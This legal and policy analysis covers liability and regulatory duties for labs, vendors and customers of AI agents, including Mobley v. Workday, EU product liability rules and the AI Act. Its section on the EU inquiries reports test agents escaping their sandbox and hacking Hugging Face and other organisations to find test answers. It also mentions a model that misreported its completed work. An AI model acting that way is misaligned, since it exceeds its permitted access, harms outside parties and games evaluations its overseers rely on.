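To win a negligence claim, a person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, broke that duty, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. A vendor that sold an untested agent might well have been careless, but most US states follow some version of the economic loss rule, which generally stops a buyer from suing in negligence over a purely financial loss that its contract could have dealt with. A bank that spends $2 million on reopening old cases has suffered that kind of loss. It could have paid more for a higher liability cap, and judges are reluctant to grant protection that a buyer chose not to pay for. The rule has exceptions for fraud and, in some states, for false statements made carelessly, but a non-reliance clause like Thomson Reuters' makes both harder to use.

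Although an account holder had no chance to bargain with the vendor, courts are still wary of letting strangers recover purely financial losses in negligence, because one mistake can cost thousands of people money, including many the defendant never dealt with. Courts are much more willing to compensate physical injury. If a hospital's agent leaves an allergy out of a patient's notes and the patient has a severe reaction, the economic loss rule does not bar a claim for that injury.

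Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product can be liable to people who never bought it, in some cases even if the maker was careful. The law mostly covers injury and property damage. US courts developed it for physical goods and still disagree about whether software counts as a product.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The judge also let the mother pursue Google as well as the company selling the app, on the theory that Google had supplied a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested either point.

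The theory could matter to a lab that works closely with a vendor. Under a rule that many US courts follow, a company that supplies a sound component can still be liable if it played a substantial part in building that component into the finished product and the combination was defective. A lab that only sells access to its model can argue that it played no such part, but this is harder to argue if its forward-deployed engineers helped design the agent. Even then, the lab's standard terms may let it recover what it pays from the vendor.

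### Mobley v. Workday

A discrimination claim doesn't require physical injury or property damage, and the most closely watched US case against a vendor of AI software is a discrimination case. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that had rejected him. Mobley is an African American man over forty who has a degree from a historically Black college and suffers from anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to handle applications, and that all of them rejected him. He says he sent one application at 12:55 am and was rejected within the hour, and that the requirements for another job matched the work he was already doing as a contractor at Hewlett Packard.

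His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. He has to show a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that the practice caused the disparity, but he doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

Workday replied that it only sold software, whereas the statutes cover employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defence in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of somebody who acts on another's behalf, so the agent would be Workday, not its program. A company can be liable if employers delegate a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting applicants.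 Lin thought it made no difference whether the company did that work with people or with software.

At the hearing, Lin had given Workday's lawyers a hypothetical. A vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. The employers haven't discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor isn't their agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

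Lin also explained which vendors would not be agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker plays no part in the decision. Neither does the company whose email program carries the rejection. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, did play a part because they recommended some candidates and rejected others.

The ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Judge Lin decided that a vendor can be an employer's agent but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. She dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency. Her reasoning also depends on how employment statutes define "employer", so it doesn't automatically extend to software that investigates bank customers.

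### From one applicant to 15,000

Federal age discrimination law lets people join a lawsuit as a "collective" if their situations are similar enough, but unlike members of a typical class action, they have to opt in. In the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin let Mobley's lawyers notify other applicants aged 40 and over, finding that the applicants shared one central question, whether Workday's system put older people at a disadvantage. The test at this early stage is easy to pass, and Workday could ask her to reconsider once both sides had exchanged evidence.

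Workday answered that it doesn't recommend applicants, apparently because its system can't reject anyone without the employer's involvement. Lin was not persuaded, since software can take part in a decision without making it alone. Requiring the customer to confirm an agent's recommendations may prevent a bad decision, but on this reasoning it doesn't by itself exempt the vendor from discrimination law.

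Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join the lawsuit against Workday over its AI hiring software, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' side. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reported that more than 15,000 joined.

Workday's attempts to narrow the case on legal grounds mostly failed in 2026. On March 6 Lin confirmed that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims over age. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, was surprised that Workday had argued otherwise, against decades of legal practice. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal that point before trial, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agencies that enforce civil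 rights law to stop using disparate impact, Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. The order doesn't stop private plaintiffs such as Mobley from bringing these claims.

A June 22 ruling may matter more to other vendors. It let the plaintiffs add claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too, but Lin held that an agent is liable for its own conduct, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. A vendor in Workday's position therefore can't avoid liability just by showing that the employer did nothing wrong.

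### What the applicants still have to prove

The plaintiffs have so far had more success with their legal arguments than with obtaining evidence. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge denied their request for the results of Workday's own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Workday did not waive the privilege by publishing a fact sheet that mentions its bias testing. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests its product and still withhold the results from people who say the product harmed them.

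The plaintiffs also wanted the applicants' data. The magistrate judge found that they hadn't shown that Workday controlled the data, because it belongs to Workday's customers. Some of those customers had sent the plaintiffs back to Workday when asked for it. The judge encouraged everyone involved to resolve this together.

In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether the design discriminates, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. On November 10 Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective.

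Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. The case now concerns three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another rates how well an application fits, and the third searches for past applicants who might suit a new job. Workday argues that two companies built them, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that any feature assessed them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because data was lacking, and declined to give an opinion on cause.

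Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If the tools were causing the harm, one would expect the results to differ. But people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected, so their accounts are a poor way to measure any difference. A proper comparison would need the ages and results of all applicants to both groups of employers, and the plaintiffs have had trouble getting that kind of data.

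Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, Workday wants her to dismiss the members' claims but leave each member free to sue alone. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that expense and complexity make individual suits unrealistic. Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools consider only qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

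Even a complete victory for Mobley wouldn't settle whether the lab is liable. Workday either developed the challenged features itself or acquired them by buying HiredScore in 2024, so these rulings don't cover a separate firm that supplies a general model. A court could reasonably decide either way about such a firm. Employers don't delegate hiring to it, which makes it more like the maker of a spreadsheet, but a model that reads and rates résumés takes part in the hiring decision, and a spreadsheet doesn't. A lab that helped design the screening agent would have a weaker defense than one that only supplied the model.

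### Blaming the machine in California

In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he claimed it, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

California has barred that kind of argument since January 1, 2026, when AB 316 took effect. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording probably covers everyone from the lab to the bank.

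The law has a limited effect. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for senators before the vote, cites the Air Canada case and reports no known case in which the defence succeeded. The law also creates no new right to sue, so an account holder still has to bring and prove a claim under some other law.

Defendants keep their ordinary defences. Business groups had worried that the bill would stop them from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved, and the Senate amended it to make clear that it wouldn't. A defendant may still argue that its product didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. A lab can therefore blame the vendor's instructions, the vendor can blame the bank's settings, and the bank can blame the lab and the vendor, but none of them can blame the agent itself.

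### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone much further to protect people who suffer physical harm. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It also counts software as a product, even when customers only reach it over the internet, which settles a question that still divides US courts. Free products are covered too if a company supplies them in the course of business, so calling an agent a beta wouldn't by itself exempt it.

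A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe, so the labs' standard advice to check a model's answers would not protect them here.

Suppose the agent that left out the allergy was used in a European hospital. The patient could claim against the vendor that made it. If the model itself was defective and made the agent defective, she could also claim against the lab, as the maker of a component. If both were liable, she could recover the full amount from either, and they would then have to divide the bill between themselves. If the lab has no base in the EU, she may be able to claim from the company that imported the product or from the lab's EU representative. The vendor couldn't reduce what it owes by arguing that a doctor should have noticed the missing allergy.

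Vendors and labs also stay responsible for defects they introduce later through updates they control. A vendor that moves its agent to a new model can't rely on the old version having been safe. If the change is big enough to alter the risk in a way the vendor hadn't planned for, the law may treat the result as a new product. An agent sold before December could then fall under the new rules.

The directive makes a case like this easier to prove in several ways. Once the patient has made her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in a form that people can understand, while protecting trade secrets. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

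- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules, including any rule that requires it to keep a log
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The directive's example is a case in which she would have to explain how an AI system works internally. Companies can contest all of these presumptions. They can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, though a lab whose own tests had found it could hardly argue that.

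No contract can take these rights away from an injured person, and no national law may cap them. Anthropic's $1,000 limit for beta services would not apply to the patient's claim, but it could still matter when the vendor and Anthropic divide the compensation between them. The directive expressly allows a company that uses a small software firm's component to waive its right to recover the money from that firm. This provision doesn't cover the big labs, so the effect of their caps will probably depend on national law.

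The directive has to pass into national law before an injured person can rely on it against a private company. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done this by July 2026, and twelve other countries, including Germany and Italy, had draft laws. In a country that misses the deadline, courts will for a while have to keep applying laws written to carry out the 1985 rules.

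The directive doesn't help a bank or a law firm that has lost money. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy don't count by themselves, although people can still sue over them under other laws. Most agents that vendors sell to banks and law firms handle money and documents, and their mistakes usually cause harm that the directive doesn't cover.

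### A job, a citation and a bank account

Suppose a vendor sells hospitals an agent that ranks nurses' job applications and places older applicants lower. In the United States, a 55-year-old nurse could sue the hospital as the employer and, on Lin's reasoning, the vendor as the hospital's agent. She would need figures showing how the system ranked people of different ages. If the vendor tested for age differences under its lawyers' direction, she may never see the results. In the EU, the product liability rules wouldn't help her with a discrimination complaint, so she would have to rely on equality law.

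The lawyer would probably bear the loss from a false citation. Suppose a research agent invents a case, a lawyer puts it in a brief, and the client loses. The client can sue the law firm for poor work, and the court may fine the lawyer. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. The firm will recover little from the vendor, because their contract makes the firm responsible for checking the output. The client would also have difficulty recovering from the vendor, having no contract with it and having lost only money. US courts sometimes compensate people for relying on carelessly false information, but usually only those the supplier meant to inform, and the vendor of a research tool means to inform lawyers, not their clients. Under the EU's product liability rules, information as such is not a product.

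The owner of a wrongly frozen bank account has a harder case. Suppose a bank's agent mistakes a café's holiday takings for money laundering, an analyst agrees, and the bank freezes the account for three weeks. The owner can't pay her staff and loses a supplier. Her contract is with the bank, and account agreements often allow a bank to hold money it suspects is criminal. US law also protects banks from being sued for reporting suspicious activity. That protection may not cover the freeze, which is a separate act from the report. But the bank isn't allowed to tell her whether it filed a report, and she may never see the part of the file that explains the freeze. Her negligence claim against the vendor would be for financial loss alone, as would a claim under the EU rules unless the episode had made her ill. In California, AB 316 would stop the bank from arguing that the agent acted on its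 own, but the bank would more likely argue that its analyst had good reason to be suspicious.

### Should the cheapest preventer pay?

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the next one, and society spends as little as possible on accidents and precautions together. US negligence law contains a similar idea in a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant is careless if

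*B < P × L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the chance of the accident without it and *L* the size of the loss.

If liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, the lawyer should be liable for a false citation, as the law already holds. She can look up a case in a minute, and she knows which ones matter to her brief. For a hidden flaw in an agent, the same argument points to the vendor. Suppose, using invented figures, that a flaw makes an agent wrongly flag 100 account holders a year and each loses $3,000, for a total of $300,000 a year. The vendor could find and fix the flaw for $100,000. The 200 banks that use the agent could catch the errors by checking more carefully, but at $5,000 each, that would cost $1 million. Retraining the model might cost the lab even more. The vendor can therefore prevent the harm most cheaply, for a third of what account holders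 lose in a year.

However, the vendor will compare the $100,000 cost of the fix with the damages it expects to pay, which are less than the harm the flaw causes. If only one victim in five can prove what happened, the vendor expects to pay $60,000 a year and saves money in that year by not fixing the flaw. The fix pays for itself within the year only if more than a third of the victims can prove their claims.

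Proof is a bigger problem for the cheapest-preventer argument than for most legal rules, because the cheapest preventer depends on what caused the harm. If the agent missed a second bank account, the vendor should pay if its search tool was the cause, and the bank should pay if it had denied the agent access to that account. A court that can't tell which happened can't apply the rule. In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs have struggled even to establish which applicants the software assessed. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent cases in which a claim could fail without the court deciding whether the employer had used AI.

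The EU directive avoids part of this difficulty. A patient who has shown that both the agent and the model inside it were defective can collect damages from either company, without working out which could have prevented the harm at lower cost. The contracts between the companies then determine how they split the damages, and on the labs' standard terms the vendor is likely to pay most of them, even when the lab could have fixed the fault for less. The lab then has little financial reason to fix it, apart from the risk that an injured person will sue it directly.

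A presumption against whoever fails to produce the records seems more promising. The vendor is usually the party that could most easily have recorded a failure, because it runs the agent and sees every request the agent makes, whereas nobody can say in advance who could most easily have prevented an unknown failure. If a missing log counted against the vendor, it would have good reason to keep one, and a complete log would also protect a careful vendor from paying for a bank's mistakes. The directive already works this way where the law requires a log, but the café owner can't use it because she has lost only money.

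## What do regulators require of the lab, the vendor and the customer?

Regulators can demand documents, tests and logs before an agent has harmed anyone, whereas courts can deal with a mistake only after it has caused harm. The European Union has rules for every company in the chain, though the most demanding don't apply until the end of 2027. In the United States, California and New York regulate the labs, while bank supervisors, courts and state bars regulate many of the customers. US rules cover vendors much less, but FIS is an exception because bank supervisors can examine it directly.

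### Provider, downstream provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act assigns duties according to what a company does, whatever its contracts call it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A downstream provider builds a system on its own or another company's model. A deployer uses a system in its work. If FIS sold its anti-money-laundering agent in Europe, Anthropic would be the provider of the model, FIS the downstream provider and the bank the deployer.

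OpenAI provides both Astra for Law and the model underneath it, whereas Harvey builds on other companies' models. This difference affects who supervises them. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with the AI Act's transparency rules and bans on certain practices when a system's provider also made the model, and national authorities supervise most other systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A German law firm that buys both products therefore has two suppliers that answer to different regulators on these rules.

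A vendor can also become the provider of a model by modifying one. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that this happens when the vendor's extra training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If a lab used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model, the vendor would have to use more than 10²⁶. Writing instructions and connecting tools don't count because they involve no training. Labs seldom publish the original figure, and if a vendor can't find or estimate it, a much lower threshold applies, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the most capable class of models. Few vendors will reach even that threshold by accident, because the training would cost millions of dollars.

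### What the lab has to tell the vendor

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a lab to keep two sets of documents about each model. Regulators can request the first, which describes how the lab trained and tested the model and includes its evaluation results. The second is for companies that intend to build on the model. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and let them meet their own duties under the Act.

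Annex XII to the Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation that the lab must give the vendor. They include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use rules, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The list doesn't mention evaluation results. A vendor that wants to know how often a model falsely reports having finished a task therefore has to rely on the Act's general wording about limitations. The lab may reply that the details are a trade secret, which the Act also protects.

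The general wording still gives vendors some protection. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably tell users what work it had done. If OpenAI had released it in Europe without disclosing this fault, it would have been hard to argue that vendors had a good understanding of its limitations. Labs that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also agreed to answer vendors' requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

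### High-risk systems and the written agreement

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The provider must manage the system's risks, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and assess whether it meets the rules before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. In the café example, the police rang six months after the analyst closed the case, so logs kept for the minimum period would only just have been available.

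These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, postponed them. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses now have until December 2, 2027, and systems that fall under EU product-safety laws have until August 2, 2028. The first group includes employment and credit assessment, and the second includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

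An agent that ranks nurses' job applications would be high-risk, and so would the agent FIS plans for credit decisions if a European bank used it to assess individual borrowers. The anti-money-laundering agent probably wouldn't be, because the list doesn't name that use and its entry on credit scoring exempts the detection of financial fraud. A legal research tool for law firms probably wouldn't be either, since the entry on justice concerns courts. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

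A vendor that builds its own hiring agent is the provider from the start. The European Commission's *Article 25* covers companies that become the provider later, by putting their name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A bank that buys an agent for summarising documents and uses it to score loan applicants takes on a provider's duties because it has given the agent a high-risk purpose. The same applies to a vendor that turns a lab's general assistant into a hiring tool.

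The original provider must then help. Since the 2026 amendment, it has to supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the provider clearly stated beforehand that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, so a cautious lab has good reason to state this.

A separate rule on suppliers doesn't offer that way out. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amended text lists AI models among those parts, so the rule covers the labs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, explains that the aim is to let providers that depend on others' inputs meet their obligations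 in full. A lab's standard online terms are a written agreement, but terms that mostly disclaim responsibility hardly specify what help a vendor will get. Vendors of hiring and credit agents have until December 2027 to obtain better terms, and the rule gives even a small vendor an argument that it lacked in ordinary negotiations.

### Does early access place a model on the market?

A lab's duties toward vendors begin when it places a model on the EU market. If early access counts as placing the model on the market, the vendor should get the documentation on the first day of testing. Otherwise, the vendor may have to wait until release, after it has already built its product.

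Placing a model on the market means first "making available" the model in the EU, which means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free. The definition does not require a minimum number of recipients or a public launch. The European Commission takes the same view in its guidelines, under which a model is on the market once its developer first makes it available to a downstream company in the EU, even if only through an API or a cloud service. On this reading, giving one vendor in Paris an API key to an unreleased model would trigger all of the lab's duties.

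However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Recital 25, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends this exemption to "product-oriented" testing. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. The European Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), which the guidelines cite for the meaning of placing on the market, treats pre-production units handed over for testing as still in manufacture. An unreleased model that the lab is still changing looks much like a pre-production unit.

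In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS says Anthropic could probably use this exemption for Glasswing, its trusted-access programme for Mythos. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. CMS believes Glasswing probably doesn't count as such testing, but this is debatable because members were looking for flaws in software already in use. A Commission spokesman sounded more concerned about Mythos in April, when he told reporters that Anthropic had to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. But he was describing Anthropic's commitments under the code of practice, which doesn't establish that the model was on the market.

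The exemption ends once the model is placed on the market, so it can't settle the dispute over whether giving a vendor access counts as placing it on the market. The Commission's guidelines don't help much. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the AI Office had promised to clarify what applies during development but then explained very little. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) questions how prototyping can count as use for the sole purpose of research.

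On the most sensible reading, the exemption probably depends on what the vendor does with the model. If a vendor runs an unreleased model on 300 old cases, reports the faults and deletes the results, that is testing in the ordinary sense, and the lab has a good claim to the exemption. If the vendor puts the same model into a product and a bank uses it on this week's alerts, the bank is relying on the model commercially, and calling the product a beta shouldn't change that. A pilot in which one law firm tries the product on live matters, as CoCounsel's American testers did, falls between these cases. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Such testing counts as a market launch unless it meets set conditions, which in some cases include a written plan. The definition covers systems and not models, so it is unclear how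 it would apply to the lab.

American vendors could also become subject to EU rules unintentionally. If a lab gives a vendor early access in New York and the vendor sells the resulting product in Europe, the guidelines treat the model as placed on the EU market at that point. The lab is normally the model's provider, but if it had clearly excluded use in the EU, the vendor becomes the provider and must document a model whose training it knows nothing about. A vendor should check the preview terms for such an exclusion before admitting any European customer to a pilot.

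### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission is already arguing over the same exemption in a more dramatic case. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. An agent found an unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found the three attacks on outside organisations that it disclosed in July.

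OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the hacks by AI agents before they told the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By early September, OpenAI had also sent the Commission a report on agents that had hijacked a German website, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. By mid-October, the AI Office had asked both labs for more information about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring of how people use the models.

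Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found a breach. If it does, it can fine a lab up to 3 percent of the lab's annual worldwide sales.

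Some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply, because the labs were testing models and the law exempts testing before release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that testing is exempt, but said the rules apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

The Act's wording gives that view limited support. No clause ends the exemption because of an accident, and an escape isn't "testing in real-world conditions" as the Act defines it, since nobody set out to gather data that way. The Commission would have a stronger case with any model that was already on sale, because a lab must keep assessing the risks of its most capable models after release. Bloomberg's sources suggest another option, treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal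 research. Timing is also a difficulty, because the escapes disclosed in July happened before August 2, when the Commission gained its power to fine model providers.

The outcome will matter even to vendors that have never tested a hacking agent. If affecting the EU market is enough to end the exemption, a lab would struggle to claim the exemption for an unreleased model that harms a European bank's customers through a vendor's pilot.

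### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. CMS notes that the law doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model, and calls the maximum fine of $1 million per violation "hardly a major disincentive".

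The lab has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face therefore probably wouldn't qualify under that heading, and an agent's recommendation to close the wrong money-laundering case certainly wouldn't.

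SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about early access. A lab "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use or for combination with other software, but not when the third party's primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The lab therefore doesn't have to publish the public report when a vendor only tests an unreleased model. If the vendor uses the model to serve its customers, evaluation is no longer the primary purpose.

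New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's law and set it to take effect on January 1, 2027. Labs must report incidents within 72 hours, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The same department supervises Amalgamated Bank, FIS's design partner. It could soon hold both a lab's incident report and the examination file of a bank that uses the lab's model, but the act doesn't require it to warn the bank.

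Neither law puts duties on a vendor that only builds on a model, or on the vendor's customers. Both laws may face a federal challenge, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to contest state AI laws, but the order doesn't itself suspend them.

### Banks and their suppliers

US bank supervisors hold a bank responsible for work it hires others to do. In June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance covering supplier relationships from planning and selection through the contract and monitoring to termination. A bank should find out which subcontractors its vendor depends on, and for the FIS agent those include Anthropic. A bank also can't hand off its duty to report suspicious activity. It normally has 30 days from detecting the relevant facts to file a report,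 and an agent's mistake doesn't extend the deadline.

Supervisors also expect banks to check their models. The 2011 guidance called for people who hadn't built a model to test its assumptions and results. The three agencies replaced it in April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI out of the new version, saying the technology is too new and changes too fast. Banks still have to manage the risks under general principles. As a result, detailed guidance covers a statistical model that scores transactions but not the agent that investigates the resulting alerts, even though the agent is much harder to test.

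Federal supervisors can examine FIS directly. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them examine a company that performs certain services for a bank as if the bank were doing the work on its own premises. The FDIC used this power after thieves broke into FIS's systems in 2011. It examined the company's security and in 2013 sent client banks a critical report, according to the journalist Brian Krebs. Such reports are confidential, but banks under contract with the supplier can get them. A bank considering the agent should ask whether examiners have looked at the agent.

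It is less clear whether examiners could inspect Anthropic. The law covers services performed for a bank "by contract or otherwise", which may be broad enough to include a subcontractor. The Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia in 2019, so supervisors sometimes look beyond the bank's immediate supplier. But Anthropic could argue that it sells a general tool to FIS and does no banking work.

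A 2021 rule requires service companies to tell affected banks as soon as possible about a computer-security incident that seriously disrupts their service for four hours or more. The bank must notify its supervisor of a serious incident within 36 hours. The rule could cover an agent that goes down for a day, but it probably doesn't cover one that keeps running and gives bad advice for a month, even though that may do more harm.

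The EU is stricter about suppliers than the US. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A bank must keep a register of its technology contracts, and each contract must state where the supplier processes data and when the bank may end the contract. For important functions, the bank also needs audit rights, notice of changes that could affect the service and a tested exit plan. DORA requires much the same clauses that a US bank has to negotiate for.

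DORA also lets EU authorities supervise "critical" technology suppliers directly. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including FIS, Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. European supervisors can therefore question the vendor and the cloud company about an agent, but they have to go through one of the lab's customers to question the lab. None of this applies yet to FIS's anti-money-laundering agent, because FIS sells it only to US banks.

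### A lawyer's duty to check

The rules on using CoCounsel apply to the lawyer, and no regulator examines the product the way bank supervisors examine FIS. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is the main national statement on lawyers' use of generative AI. It isn't binding, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool's limits, protect client information, supervise the people who use the tool and avoid misleading a court. They also can't bill a client for hours that the tool saved.

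How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. The ABA accepts that a product designed for legal work may need less checking, especially if the lawyer has found it reliable before. In its example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts needn't read them all if she has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller sample and found them accurate. This advice is practical, but a small sample proves little, as with a bank's test on old cases. Even if 50 summaries are all correct, the tool's error rate could still be 6 percent. The result also applies only to the model she tested, which the vendor may have since replaced.

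Checking only a sample of the citations in a court filing isn't enough. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious New York firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a filing that contained AI-invented material. Opposing lawyers had noticed the errors. The firm already required its lawyers to verify AI output, but they hadn't done so, and a second review missed the mistakes too. Two months earlier, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief with fabricated quotations, and made clear that it would have been more lenient if she had been candid about it. Neither court sought payment from the software's maker.

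The confidentiality duty is harder to meet because it depends on facts that only the vendor knows. The ABA says lawyers should obtain a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from it, and that a standard clause in an engagement letter is not enough. A lawyer can ask whether the tool trains on her files, but she may not think to ask whether the vendor has switched to a model whose lab keeps a copy for 30 days.

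### Duties by party

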